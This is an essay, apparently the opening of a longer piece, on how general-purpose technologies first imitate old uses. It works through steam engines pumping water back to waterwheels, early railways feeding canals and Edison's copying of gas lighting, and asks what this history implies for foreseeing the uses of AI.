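# How general-purpose technologies first imitate old uses, and what that implies for foreseeing the uses of AI

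## What a general-purpose technology is and what counts as imitating an old use

In 1813 the engineer William Brunton built a steam locomotive that pushed itself along with two mechanical legs, roughly as a horse does. The economist Michael Perelman reports that the legs worked until the boiler exploded in 1815. Later railways used locomotives with wheels driven by the engine.

Brunton's locomotive is a small example of a pattern historians often find in technologies with many uses. People first give the new machine an old job and do it in more or less the old way. Uses that the older machine could never have served tend to arrive later, sometimes decades later, and few people seem to have expected them at the outset. It is now common to argue from this pattern that if people in the 1880s could not see what electricity was for, then today's predictions about artificial intelligence are probably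 just lists of old jobs. Whether the history supports that argument depends on exactly what it claims, so its terms need to be defined first.

### The definition

Economists call steam power, electricity and the computer general-purpose technologies. The term became standard after a 1995 article by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, quotes their definition, under which a general-purpose technology has a "potential for pervasive use in a wide range of sectors" and is technologically dynamic, meaning that it keeps getting better.

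Improvements in the technology also lead to innovation in the industries that use it. Suppose a chip maker halves the price of a circuit. A maker of hearing aids can now afford to design one that filters out background noise, which wasn't worthwhile at the old price. Hearing-aid makers then buy more chips, which gives the chip maker both the money and a reason to improve them again. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg called this link an innovational complementarity, meaning that research in the industry that uses the technology yields more because the technology has improved.

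Putting these together, a general-purpose technology is one used across many sectors that keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. (Economists shorten the phrase to GPT, but those letters now also name a family of AI models.)

In 1998 Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw turned the idea into four tests. As David and Wright (2003) list them in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, the technology must have:

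1. plenty of room to get better and to be developed further;
2. many different uses;
3. a possible place in many kinds of product and production process;
4. strong complementarities with other technologies, whether these exist already or are still to come.

The tests about uses and about products overlap, and *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure* (Cave, Waterson and Battisti, 2023) merges them in its version of the list. The technologies that Lipsey and his co-authors thought would pass the tests range from the waterwheel to the laser and the internet, and include ways of organising work such as mass production. David and Wright wonder whether history has been long enough for so many revolutions.

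Twenty years later the same three economists, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, expanded the tests to six in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. One addition relevant to imitation is that technologies that become general-purpose typically begin crude, "often with a narrow range of uses". On their account, the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but no one can identify the year it became one.

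So economists award the label largely in hindsight, and a list of general-purpose technologies contains only those that spread beyond their first uses. It leaves out candidates such as the hydrogen fuel cell, which Bekar and colleagues think had many of the right characteristics but never became efficient enough to spread. We therefore learn nothing from the fact that the listed technologies gained further uses, but we can still learn from the record how different those uses were, how long they took, and who saw them coming.

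### Complements, redesign and lag

A complement is something else, such as a second invention, a skill, a network or a law, that must exist before a technology pays off fully. The benefit of electronic medical records, for example, seems to have depended partly on skilled workers. Agrawal and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Dranove and others of American hospitals that adopted such records. Hospitals in cities with many health-IT workers were more likely to cut their costs, though only after several years. Hospitals elsewhere still had substantially higher costs six years after adoption, with little benefit.

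Economists use the term "co-invention" for the work that users must put into a new technology. Much of it is redesign, which means rebuilding a product, a workplace or an organisation around what the technology makes possible. Redesign takes time, which accounts for a good part of the lag between a technology's first commercial use and its large measurable effects.

Economists usually measure those effects by total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. It rises when the same workers and machines produce more. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright attribute the faster growth partly to factories designed around electric motors.

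Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* builds the lag into a formal model of growth. In the model, each new general-purpose technology starts a cycle. People first invest in complements, while output and productivity grow slowly or even fall. Growth speeds up only once enough complements exist. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, whose work Agrawal and colleagues summarise, found a similar pattern in firms, whose measured productivity falls in the early years after they invest in information technology and later rises. They trace the fall to spending on intangible assets.

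A long lag is common but not part of the definition. Bekar and colleagues count the laser as a general-purpose technology because astronomers, shops and hospitals all depend on it, yet it caused no upheaval. They attribute this to lasers fitting into the existing economy. If they are right, the length of a lag depends less on how many uses a technology has than on how much people must rebuild to use it.

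### Three things that people can imitate

A use is imitative when the new technology does an existing job in much the same way as before. This definition doesn't specify what people are copying, and there are at least three possibilities.

Early uses of a new technology can copy an older technology's function, meaning the job it does. In a 1966 remark reprinted in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*, the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan pointed to late-night television, which was showing old cinema films. Early uses can also copy the form, meaning the look and layout. *Streams of consciousness will kill off websites* (The Japan Times, 2013) describes how researchers at Xerox PARC in the early 1970s drew the computer screen as a desk with little pictures of documents and folders on it. Or they can copy the organisation, meaning how people arrange work around the technology.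 Factory owners did this when they added electric motors to plants laid out for water and steam power.

New technologies copy an old form without the old use, or the old use without the form, more often than popular accounts suggest. Brunton's locomotive copied both the horse's job and its legs. The motor car stopped looking like a carriage but still moved people along roads. The computer desktop still has folders, but people use it for things nobody did at a wooden desk. A technology's old-fashioned form is therefore poor evidence that people use it in an old-fashioned way.

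A new use is one that the older technology could not serve, or served so badly that hardly anyone tried it. Telling new uses from imitations takes some judgement. Bekar and colleagues observe that some electrified household goods were wholly new, while others were motorised versions of machines that people had worked by hand or foot. In a middle case, the job is old but redesign has changed how people do it, as with the assembly line for cars, which is neither a new use nor an imitation of the workshop.

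Finally, a technology can have new consequences without having new uses. McLuhan remarked in *Understanding Media* (1964) that the railway enlarged the scale of movement and transport, which already existed, and in doing so created new kinds of cities, work and leisure. The railway's use hardly changed, yet it transformed the places it served as much as anything in the nineteenth century. Bekar and colleagues accept such cases as general-purpose technologies because they consider wide use across an economy enough, even when there is only one kind of use.

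### Where the idea comes from

The observation that new machines first copy the form of old tools is at least as old as Marx's *Capital Volume One* (1867). A footnote compares the modern power loom with the first one, and the blast furnace's blowing apparatus with early mechanical copies of the bellows. Its most striking example is the attempt to build a locomotive with two feet that it raised from the ground in turn. Marx thought a machine takes its own shape only after the science of mechanics has developed and people have gained practical experience.

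The best-known label for this pattern, "horseless carriage", began as an ordinary name for the early car. HumanProgress, a website on long-run improvements in living standards, compares it to "cordless phone", which also names a thing by what it lacks. The phrase later became a metaphor for failing to see what a new thing can do. In 2007, a writer at the Institute for the Future of the Book applied it to how people think about reading on screens. The writer did not know who had started the metaphor but guessed that McLuhan had a hand in it.

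McLuhan did more than anyone to spread the idea that new technologies first imitate old uses, though people tend to quote two of his claims as one. *Understanding Media* describes a permanent condition in which the content of any medium is always another medium: speech is the content of writing, writing of print, and print of the telegraph. The book also describes a stage at the start of every innovation, when people obtain the new effect "by the old method", and cites the names "wireless" and "horseless carriage" as symptoms. Two years later McLuhan applied this second claim to computers, whose first jobs had been old ones such as card catalogues.

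In a 1974 letter to the Canadian prime minister Pierre Trudeau, McLuhan described a "law of implementation", by which people use the new thing for the old purpose and ignore its tendency to destroy that purpose. "Law" is too strong a word, because he argued from examples, such as the buggy-whip holders he said the first motor cars carried (McLuhan 1966), and examples cannot show that every innovation must go through the same phase.

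Economists arrived at a related idea while trying to explain why measured productivity grew slowly in the 1980s even though computers were spreading quickly. The economic historian Paul David, in *Computer and Dynamo* (1989), compared the computer with the electric dynamo and called both "general purpose engines", some years before Bresnahan and Trajtenberg published. Unlike McLuhan's work, this research is supported by dates and productivity figures, but it is mostly about organisation. It shows that factory owners kept old layouts for a long time, often because the old plant still worked and replacing it was not profitable. They may have known perfectly well what a better factory would look like.

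### Three claims in one story

The popular version of the story combines three claims:

1. The first uses of a general-purpose technology are imitative.
2. Its most important uses come later and differ in kind from the first.
3. Nobody could have foreseen those later uses at the start.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. The railway may have imitated an old use without its own use changing much afterwards. It took over carrying coal and passengers and kept carrying them, though at a scale that changed much around it. Whether later uses matter most also depends on how importance is measured, and money spent, hours of use and total factor productivity may well lead to different answers. Because only technologies that spread are called general-purpose, some growth in the number of uses follows from the definition.

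The claim about foresight is the strongest of the three and the hardest to check. A historian who finds no early prediction of a use has shown only that people did not foresee it, not that they could not have. It also matters how detailed a prediction must be to count. Naming a particular use is much harder than foreseeing that a technology will be widely useful, and naming the decade as well is harder still.

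The limited evidence at this general level is mixed. Bekar and colleagues say that observers recognised early that biotechnology and nanotechnology might become general-purpose, but were surprised by how widely the computer and the internet came to be used. Marx credited James Watt with describing the steam engine in a 1784 patent as a machine for industry in general, and with naming applications, including the steam hammer, that arrived only half a century later. But Watt doubted that steam engines would be useful in ships.

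The steam hammer also shows why early imitation is weak evidence about whether people foresaw later uses. A use can arrive late because nobody thought of it, or because somebody did but the complements were missing. Early predictions deserve little trust if nobody thought of the use, but if only the complements were missing, a careful observer might have named the use correctly and been wrong only about the date. Each of the seven cases that follow, from steam engines to language models (AI systems trained to predict text, which can then converse, write, program and act as agents), therefore needs a separate verdict on each claim.

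The foresight claim matters mostly for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. "Transformative" refers to the size of a technology's effect, not its kind, so a general-purpose technology need not be transformative. The laser, for example, is general-purpose but has changed the world far less than either revolution did.

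Agrawal and colleagues make the working assumption that AI is a general-purpose technology, either on its own or as part of a broader one. They leave open whether it is a new one or an extension of the information technology that has been spreading since the 1950s. If AI is an extension, the chatbots and coding assistants of the 2020s are late uses of the computer, some seventy years after it began to spread, and we can learn much less about them from the history of first uses.

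## Steam engines that pumped water for waterwheels

The steam engine is the oldest of the seven cases. For decades, until the 1780s, steam engines did almost nothing but pump water. When they did power machinery, they nearly always did so by lifting water that then ran down over a waterwheel, according to *The Steam Revolution*, an essay on the engine's history.

### Engines that could lift but not turn

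Thomas Savery, an English military engineer, patented the first of these engines in 1698. Savery, in *The Miner's Friend* (1702), described a boiler connected to two copper vessels. Each vessel had one pipe leading down to the water and another leading up to the outlet. The operator took each vessel through the same steps:

1. He let in steam until it had driven out the air.
2. He shut off the steam and poured cold water over the vessel. The steam inside condensed and left a partial vacuum, so the pressure of the atmosphere pushed water up from below.
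3. He let in steam again, which pressed on the water and forced it up the outlet pipe.

One vessel filled while the other emptied, so the water came out in a steady stream, 60 to 80 feet above its source. But the engine's only moving parts were its valves, so there was nothing to attach a shaft to.

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built a steam engine with a piston in 1712. The piston slid up and down in an upright cylinder, and a chain connected it to one end of a heavy rocking beam. Pump rods hung from the other end, and their weight pulled the piston up while steam filled the space beneath it. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam, atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, and the beam lifted the rods and the water with them.

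Newcomen's engine did work during only half of each cycle, because its piston pulled the beam by a chain, which can't push. This didn't matter for draining a mine, where the water could come up in bursts. But a spinning machine connected to the same beam would have sped up and slowed down with every stroke, producing thread of uneven thickness.

### How a water-returning engine worked

Savery planned from the start to drive mills by using his engine to pump water for a waterwheel. His patent covered raising water and "occasioning motion to all sorts of mill works", as quoted in *Where it all began raising water by fire*, from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET). His book listed mills first among the engine's uses, ahead of mines. For a site with only a pond and a tiny spring, he proposed a mill house 36 feet high with a cistern on the roof and a wheel of about 33 feet beside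 it. The engine would lift water from the pond to the cistern, and the same water would be reused to turn the wheel.

Nobody built such a mill in Savery's lifetime. Engineers later called the arrangement a water-returning engine, and it worked like this:

1. The engine pumps water from a lower pond to an upper one.
2. The water runs from the upper pond onto the wheel and turns it.
3. The wheel's axle drives the machines through gears and shafts.
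4. The water collects in the lower pond, and the engine lifts it again.

The upper pond smooths the motion because it receives water in bursts, one for each engine stroke, and releases it evenly.

The ironworks at Coalbrookdale in Shropshire used waterwheels to blow air into its blast furnaces, and in dry summers the company sometimes had to let a furnace go out for months. From about 1735 it used horses to pump water back up the valley, and in 1742–43 it replaced the horses with a Newcomen engine. In 1781–82 it installed a much larger engine named Resolution, from the partnership of the manufacturer Matthew Boulton and the engineer James Watt. Resolution could lift more than 2,200 gallons a minute and burned ten tons of coal a day. Watt's design condensed the steam outside the cylinder, which saved a great deal of fuel.

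In 1762 a Mr Oxley built a steam engine to wind coal out of the pit at Hartley colliery in Northumberland. He first tried to turn the winding machine directly from the engine's beam. When that failed, he used the engine to raise water for a waterwheel, which wound the coal.

The cotton mills of Lancashire took the idea furthest, because many had no useful stream. Their main supplier was Joshua Rigley, a Manchester millwright whose name historians usually spell Wrigley. He revived Savery's pump, but relied on atmospheric pressure to raise the water. Grace's Guide's *Joshua Wrigley* gives the usual lift as 16 to 20 feet. The water then fell on an overshot wheel, which takes its water near the top, and the wheel opened and closed the pump's valves.

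The whole system cost £200 in 1790, according to Nevell's *Power and Innovation* (2018), a survey of excavated engine sites around Manchester. It needed no piston or accurately bored cylinder, and its buyers paid no licence fee. When Watt's son visited Manchester in March 1791, he found that Rigley had orders for 13 engines, all for cotton machinery.

### What the detour cost

A waterwheel wasted some of the power sent through it, and the civil engineer John Smeaton had measured how much. In *An Experimental Enquiry concerning the Natural Powers of Water and Wind* (1759), he reported running water over model wheels two feet high and recording how much weight each could lift, and how far. Overshot wheels returned about two-thirds of the water's power on average, ranging from 52 to 76 per cent. Undershot wheels, which the stream strikes near the bottom, returned about a third, because much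 of the force went into breaking up the water.

Smeaton calculated the power from the full height of the fall, since someone would have to raise the water that far to use it again. A returning engine raised the water by that height, so his figure can be used directly to estimate its losses.

According to *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*, Smeaton found in 1769 that fifteen steam engines around Newcastle raised an average of 5.59 million pounds of water by one foot for each bushel of coal. If a bushel weighed about 84 pounds, the engines turned less than 1 per cent of the coal's energy into pumping work.

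Suppose a mill owner burns one bushel in such an engine and lifts the water 20 feet:

- The engine raises 5,590,000 ÷ 20 = 279,500 pounds of water, or about 125 tons.
- As the water comes down, an overshot wheel passes on two-thirds of 5.59 million foot-pounds, which is about 3.7 million. (A foot-pound is the work of lifting one pound by one foot.)
- With the worst of Smeaton's overshot results the mill would get 2.9 million, and with the best 4.2 million. An undershot wheel would deliver only about 1.9 million.

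A small cotton-spinning mill needed about ten horsepower, or 19.8 million foot-pounds an hour. The table gives the coal it would burn per hour, first at the Newcastle average and then at the 10 million foot-pounds per bushel that the *Treatise* credits to Smeaton's improved engines. The last column is hypothetical and assumes that the same engine could have turned the mill's shaft smoothly and without loss.

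| Engine | Through an overshot wheel | Turning the shaft directly |
|---|---|---|
| Newcastle average, 1769 | 5.3 bushels | 3.5 bushels |
| Smeaton's improved engine | 3.0 bushels | 2.0 bushels |

So the wheel added half as much again to the coal bill, but a mill owner in 1770 could not buy the engine in the last column. The alternatives were to stop work in dry weather, keep horses or move to another river. Good rivers were also running short. *The Steam Revolution* reports that by the late 1700s claimants in the counties of York and Lancaster were spending £10,000 a year on lawsuits over water.

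An owner who already had a wheel could keep it and its gearing, and light the boiler only when the stream ran low. It also made sense to improve the engine before getting rid of the wheel, because the better engine in the table burns less coal working through a wheel than the average engine would have burned without a wheel.

Using steam engines to pump water back to waterwheels was not economical everywhere. A brass works near Bristol started doing this around 1750 and stopped after about twenty years, partly because of the cost of fuel.

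### Watt's rotative engine

Mill owners wanted an engine that could turn a shaft before anyone could sell them a good one. The Hopkin Thomas Project, a local history website, records that Samuel Rowe of Macclesfield wrote to Boulton and Watt in June 1775 to ask about a "steam-wheel". At the time, the firm's first engine was pumping water back to the waterwheel at its works in Soho, near Birmingham. Watt had designed a steam wheel, in which steam pushed slugs of mercury round a hollow ring, but it never worked well despite years of tinkering.

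Some of the best engineers thought the problem had no solution. Smeaton wrote that the rocking beam of a steam engine could not "ever produce a perfect circular motion" like that of a waterwheel, and he recommended returning engines instead. John Stewart, who took up the question in a 1778 paper with Smeaton, *Of the further use of steam engines*, thought the crank was obvious in theory but impossible in practice.

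They were proved wrong within a few years. In 1779 Matthew Wasborough of Bristol patented an engine that turned a shaft through pulleys and ratchets, with a heavy flywheel to keep it moving between strokes. In 1780 John Pickard, a Birmingham button-maker, patented the use of a crank in place of the ratchets. His patent kept Watt from using a crank, so Watt's employee William Murdoch devised a pair of gears, one circling the other, that did the same job.

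Watt then made the engine's own motion more even. He made the engine double-acting, so that steam drove the piston in both directions and there was no idle stroke. The piston now had to push the beam as well as pull it, so he replaced the chain with a linkage of rigid rods. He also added a governor, a pair of spinning weights that flew outwards as the engine sped up and partly closed the steam valve.

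Boulton had pressed Watt to do all this. In 1781 he told him that people in London, Manchester and Birmingham were "Steam Mill Mad", and warned him that the market for mine pumps was nearly full. By 1800, according to *The Steam Revolution*, the firm had sold 278 rotative engines and 171 pumping engines.

Richard Arkwright's cotton mill at Shudehill in Manchester moved from a steam-fed waterwheel to direct steam power in about ten years. Nevell reports that Arkwright may first have tried to run some of the machinery directly from an engine with a crank and a wooden flywheel. By about 1783 the mill had a returning engine, which pumped water back up to a 28-foot waterwheel. In 1792 new owners replaced the waterwheel with a 40-horsepower Watt engine and put its flywheel in the old wheel pit.

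The change was not always so quick, or even in one direction. Resolution worked for almost forty years, although the rotative engine surpassed its design almost as soon as Resolution started running. Around 1815 the owners of New Islington Mill, also in Manchester, added a waterwheel with one of Rigley's pumps, even though they already had an engine that turned their machinery. Nevell finds no clear reason for it.

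Even the rotative engine imitated the waterwheel in one important respect, since it took the wheel's place at the end of the same shafts. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) found that American factories that moved from water to steam before 1870 kept distributing power through the same belts and line shafts (long rotating shafts under the ceiling) and made no major changes to their layout. Manufacturers chose steam for its direct cost and because it was available in more places and all year round.

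Most later uses of the steam engine were also old jobs. Dionysius Lardner's popular nineteenth-century guide, *The Steam Engine Explained and Illustrated*, said coal could now power spinning, weaving, printing books, grinding corn, pressing oil, forging iron and carrying goods, all of which people had done before steam.

The effects outside the factory were much newer. Manchester had no textile mills in 1780 and 86 in 1831, by Nevell's count, and its population roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1851. But well into the nineteenth century, water drove more British mills than steam did, and steam's measured contribution to productivity stayed small until about 1850.

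Savery had therefore named the engine's most important later use more than eighty years before it became common. He also expected the engine to offer more conveniences for houses and palaces "than we can at present foresee". Smeaton and Stewart also knew that mill owners wanted steam power, but they misjudged how soon someone would solve a mechanical problem.

### Railways built to feed canals

Railways also began by supporting older forms of transport. Collieries laid rails so that horses could pull heavier loads, often only as far as the nearest navigable water. In *The Coal Viewer* (1797), John Curr dates the rails he introduced at the Sheffield colliery to about 1776 and says most collieries had recently copied them.

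In the 1790s canal companies built similar railways to bring in coal and stone from hills that a canal could not easily climb. The Derby Canal opened one to Little Eaton in 1795, and the Peak Forest Canal opened one to its limestone quarries in 1796. As late as 1831 the Cromford and High Peak Railway opened as a link between two canals. In these schemes the canal was the main route, and the railway served the purpose of a cart track.

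A few people expected far more. In 1813 the American engineer Oliver Evans predicted that steam carriages would take passengers between cities at 15 or 20 miles an hour. In 1820 Thomas Gray, an Englishman, published a plan for a national network of steam railways to replace coaches and canals. The businessmen who paid for the lines tended to be more cautious. The promoters of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, mainly wanted to move goods more cheaply than the local canals did, and were surprised when passengers brought in more money than freight.

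Gray's plan looks prophetic now because railways spread roughly as he described, but it would have been hard to pick out at the time. In the 1820s and 1830s other inventors promised steam coaches on ordinary roads with just as much confidence. Several of them ran services for paying passengers, but the business soon collapsed.

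## Edison's electric light as a copy of gas lighting

Mill owners used steam engines to pump water for waterwheels because they could not yet buy a good engine that turned a shaft. Thomas Edison chose to copy gas lighting even though other inventors were already selling an electric light that looked nothing like it. One of his notebooks gives the aim of the work as "exact imitation of all done by gas", so that electric lighting could replace gas.

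The phrase appears in Dyer and Martin's *Edison, His Life and Inventions*, a 1910 biography that Edison helped to prepare. They present the notebook as part of the study of gas that he made before inventing his lamp, though they add that its entries run over two or three years. The editors of Edison's papers at Rutgers University think he probably began *Notebook #184 N-80-06-16.1* (1881) on 10 January 1881, when he already had a working lamp, and they describe it as the draft of a book to promote his system. Its cover is labelled "Prospectus Book", and about three-quarters of its 284 pages are blank. So the famous line was probably sales copy, and it goes on to promise a better light than gas gave.

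Edison described most of the plan to a newspaper in September 1878, before the notebook and more than a year before he had a lamp that lasted.

### The electric light that came first

The electric light on sale in 1878 was the arc lamp, in which current jumps a gap between two carbon rods that slowly burn away. Humphry Davy showed one at the Royal Institution in London in about 1809, powered by a battery of 2,000 cells. It remained a laboratory experiment until engineers had good dynamos, which turn a steam engine's motion into current. Dyer and Martin estimate that current from even the cheapest chemical battery cost twenty times as much as current from a dynamo. In 1858 Michael Faraday supervised the use of arc light in a lighthouse near Dover. By the late 1870s several firms were selling arc lamps for streets, foundries and mills.

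Arc lamps were far too bright for a parlour. On 8 September 1878 Edison visited William Wallace, a Connecticut manufacturer whose latest machine powered ten lights that a reporter rated at 4,000 candles. The lamp Edison later matched to a gas jet gave 16 candles.

Arc lamps, the first commercial electric lights, did the old job of lighting streets, but they were far brighter than gas jets and so not much of an imitation. They also shaped what people expected of electricity. When Edison's lamps came on in New York in 1882, some onlookers were a little disappointed at first because they had expected the glare of the arc lamps on the street poles. The New York Herald's report of that evening appears in the Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Edison's Illuminators*.

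Engineers called the problem of getting many small lights from one current "subdivision", and most experts thought it could not be solved. William Preece, one of England's leading electricians, called it "an absolute ignis fatuus", or will-o'-the-wisp, in a lecture in about February 1879. Edison took up the problem after the physicist George Barker suggested he try producing electric light in small units, like gas. He bought the back volumes of the gas journals and the proceedings of the gas engineers' societies, then went to see how New York distributed its gas.

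Within days of visiting Wallace, Edison claimed to have the answer. In the New York Sun's *Edison's Newest Marvel*, published on 16 September, he proposed to lay wires in the ground like gas pipes, reuse people's existing gas burners and chandeliers, and put a meter in every house. Householders could then turn off the gas and send the old meters back. He expected to show the public within a few weeks how cheap and bright the lights were, but it took him until 21 October 1879 to make a carbon-thread lamp that burned for more than forty hours.

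### What Edison copied

Gas companies made gas at one works and piped it to a whole district. Edison planned to do the same with electric current. In his notebook he dismissed separate generators for mills and factories as too unimportant to the public to discuss, but he sold them anyway. The first on land was installed at a New York printing firm in January 1881, according to Sulzberger's *Thomas Edison's 1882 Pearl Street Generating Station*.

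Edison also buried his conductors, although telegraph and arc-light companies hung theirs from poles. According to *Thomas Alva Edison In Menlo Park, NJ* (Harper Brothers, 1929), he pointed out that nobody put gas and water mains on stilts. He had other reasons too. Arc circuits ran at voltages that killed people, including a lineman who died on a pole within sight of New York's City Hall. Edison's low-voltage conductors were also so heavy that he may have had to bury them anyway.

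Edison planned for each lamp to give about as much light as a gas jet and for customers to pay by meter. He wrote that he had worked to make "a small light having the mildness of gas". The fittings also copied gas lighting. In September 1878 his assistant Charles Batchelor sketched electric lamps mounted on gas fixtures, with the wires running through the gas pipe. Four years later, at the New York Times, workmen hung the lamps from bronze arms attached to the paper's gas fixtures. Its reporter thought nine people in ten would not have known the rooms had electric light, except that it was brighter and much steadier.

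At Cragside, the English country house of the arms manufacturer William Armstrong, the electric lamps also imitated gas lamps, which had imitated candles, as Prospect describes.

Edison even copied the legal form of gas companies. The Edison Electric Illuminating Company, which built his first New York station, organised in December 1880 under the state's gas statutes. This put it in a class of business that the law already recognised and that regularly had to dig up streets. It still needed a franchise from the city's aldermen, which it won in April 1881.

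### Why the copy needed a new kind of lamp

To offer what gas offered, Edison had to depart from the electric lamps that other inventors had tried. The reason is the cost of copper, and it follows in three steps:

1. A gas customer can light one jet and leave the rest off. Lamps strung along a single loop of wire cannot work like this, because the whole loop goes dark when one lamp fails. Edison therefore gave each lamp its own path between two long conductors, like a rung between the sides of a ladder.
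2. The conductors must carry the current of all the lamps at once, and they waste some of the power as heat. If *N* lamps of resistance *R* burn together, their combined resistance is *R/N*. To keep the waste below a fraction *f* of the power that the lamps use, the resistance of the conductors must stay below *f* × *R/N*.
3. Conductors with less resistance must be thicker. For the same distance and the same waste, a lamp with a tenth of the resistance needs ten times as much copper.

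Suppose a station feeds 1,000 lamps, and its conductors may waste a tenth as much power as the lamps use. With lamps of 100 ohms, which is about what Edison used, the conductors can have a resistance of 0.01 ohms. With lamps of 1 ohm they can have only 0.0001 ohms, so they need a hundred times as much copper. Barker similarly compared Edison's lamps with a rival lamp that an inventor named Konn had designed in 1875. He calculated that an area needing $100,000 worth of copper for Edison's lamps would need about $200 million worth for Konn's.

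Carbon has a high resistance only if it is very thin, and a thin thread of white-hot carbon burns up at once in air. Edison could use it only after he had built pumps that lowered the air pressure in the bulb to about a millionth of normal.

Even then the copper for a whole district cost too much. In a simple layout, lamps drew current all along the conductors from the station, so the conductors had to be thick enough for the farthest lamp to burn about as brightly as the nearest. In August 1880 Edison applied for a patent on a better arrangement. He ran cables called feeders, which had no lamps on them, from the station to several points in the district, and connected the customers to mains between those points. The voltage could now drop along the feeders without making one customer's lamps much dimmer than another's.

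Models made for a later court case compared the two layouts for a square of 36 city blocks with 8,640 lamps. The simple layout needed 803,250 pounds of copper and the feeder layout needed 128,739, which cut the cost of copper from $23.24 a lamp to $3.72.

### Counting the gas jets

In 1880 Edison chose the financial district of lower Manhattan for his first commercial station because he wanted to impress the bankers and journalists who worked there. Before designing the network, he had his men find out how people in the district used gas.

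They first walked the streets on various days and counted the jets burning at each hour, up to two or three in the morning. Then they went from house to house. According to Harper Brothers' account, by the end Edison knew the number of jets in every building, the average hours they burned and what the light cost. He marked the results on large maps in coloured inks, and his mathematician, Francis Upton, helped him work out the size of the conductors block by block.

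Edison's surveyors also recorded everyone who used mechanical power, and every hoistway where an electric motor might do the lifting. The notes on the Pearl Street station in the Thomas A. Edison Papers give the reported totals as about 18,000 gas jets, 90 elevators and 80 sewing machines. The survey of gas lighting therefore also identified potential customers for uses of electricity other than light.

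### Robust design

Andrew Hargadon and Yellowlees Douglas argued in 2001 that Edison copied gas lighting as a strategy, according to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *When innovations meet institutions*. Gas was well established in American cities by 1880. Laws and contracts were written for it, and it had shaped people's ideas of what a lamp was and how to pay for light. Hargadon and Douglas think Edison won acceptance by fitting his system to these laws, contracts and ideas, even where doing so cost him a great deal of money, as it did with the meters.

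They call the approach robust design. The design's details must be "immediately effective in locating the novel product or process within the familiar world", yet leave room for people to understand and use the product differently later. The designer presents some features as familiar and others as new, and hides the rest. In Edison's case, householders saw a lamp on a gas bracket but not the feeders.

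By contrast, they think Edison's own phonograph and Prodigy, an early online service, were too unfamiliar. They also discuss TiVo, a digital video recorder that its makers presented as a slightly better VCR, although it was really a computer.

The argument explains things that engineering alone does not, such as why the new lamps were hung on the old gas brackets. But the evidence is a handful of cases whose outcomes Hargadon and Douglas already knew, and several of the resemblances have simpler explanations. Supplying thousands of rooms from one works requires a network of mains and a way to charge for use, and gas engineers had spent decades working out how to build such a system. Edison may have copied them mainly because their methods worked.

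His separate generators also fit the theory poorly. Customers who bought one had a machine in or near their own building, which was very different from having gas, and they seem to have liked it. The wholesale grocers H. K. & F. W. Thurber tried a single dynamo in 1882, soon doubled their plant, doubled it again by August and stopped using gas.

Familiarity with gas lighting also does not explain why electric light spread much further in American cities than in European ones, a difference described in Distillations. Europeans were just as familiar with it, and when their cities adopted electric light, they brought in American firms.

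### A slow victory over gas

The Pearl Street station began supplying current on 4 September 1882. Property, plant and conductors had cost about $300,000, and other expenses brought the total to more than $500,000. Sulzberger gives about 85 customers and 400 lamps on the first day. The Herald reported 3,000 lamps alight, but Sulzberger's figure is easier to believe because the company counted only 2,323 lamps installed by mid-October. About 4,100 were connected by February 1883, and within a year of opening, according to Sulzberger, the station served 513 customers with about 10,000 lamps.

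Edison's customers paid nothing for current until early 1883. Hargadon and Douglas blame the lack of a working meter. But the Herald had reported the company installing meters in buildings before the station opened, so the problem may have been getting readings reliable enough for billing. Edison could have charged a flat rate per lamp from the start, but gas customers paid for what they burned, and he wanted his customers to do the same.

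Since electric light did the same job as gas, the gas companies could compete with it directly. They cut their prices and soon had a better lamp. The Welsbach mantle, a sleeve that glows white when a gas flame heats it, gave six times the light of older gas lamps, according to a book from Open Book Publishers. It spread widely after 1885 and remained common until the 1920s. Electric bulbs powerful enough to replace it, and arc lamps as well, went on sale only in about 1910, when they used tungsten instead of carbon. So the incandescent lamp took roughly thirty years from Pearl Street to surpass gas at the job it had copied.

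Edison had expected to beat gas much sooner. In his *Technical Note* of about 1879 he concluded that electricity could provide the same light as gas at a quarter to a fifth of the cost. A writer for the Daily Graphic, a New York newspaper, was closer to the truth in September 1882, thinking it "by no means certain" that electricity would drive out gas, even if the station did everything Edison had predicted.

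### Other uses for the lighting wires

Edison always had uses other than light in mind. Investors set up the Edison Electric Light Company on 15 November 1878 to fund his experiments in return for the patents (Thomas A. Edison Papers, *Edison Electric Light Company*). Its charter already covered heat and power. Two months earlier, he had told the New York Sun that the wire that brought the light could also run an elevator or a sewing machine and cook a meal.

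Edison had a good commercial reason to want motors on the system. Pearl Street's six dynamos could power about 7,200 lamps, but in the station's first winter an average of about 1,000 were in use, or about 14 per cent of capacity. The record was 2,214, at five o'clock on a January afternoon. The boilers, dynamos and copper cost the same however much power customers used, so a customer who ran a motor at noon helped to pay for equipment that otherwise did little until dusk.

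Edison had worked this out in the same notebook that holds the line about imitating gas. He noted that people could use small motors by day or night, and that districts that bought the least light would generally buy the most power, "thus evening up whole city". His laboratory's own network was already running a few motors by March 1881. According to the Wonder Book of Knowledge's *Early Growth*, the New York company announced only in about 1887, some five years after Pearl Street opened, that it would supply power as well as light. Factories took far longer to make good use of motors.

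The first electric household appliances often drew their power from lamp sockets. Early wiring usually ended in these sockets, with no separate outlets in the wall, so makers of electric fans, irons and toasters gave them a screw fitting like the base of a bulb. Householders took out a bulb to use one.

Henry Seely, a New York inventor, patented an electric iron in June 1882, three months before Pearl Street opened. But few homes had current, and for years many small power stations ran only after dark, when people seldom ironed. In the early 1900s Earl Richardson, who worked for a power company in Ontario, California, persuaded it to generate all day on Tuesdays, the usual day for ironing. He later sold irons under the name Hotpoint.

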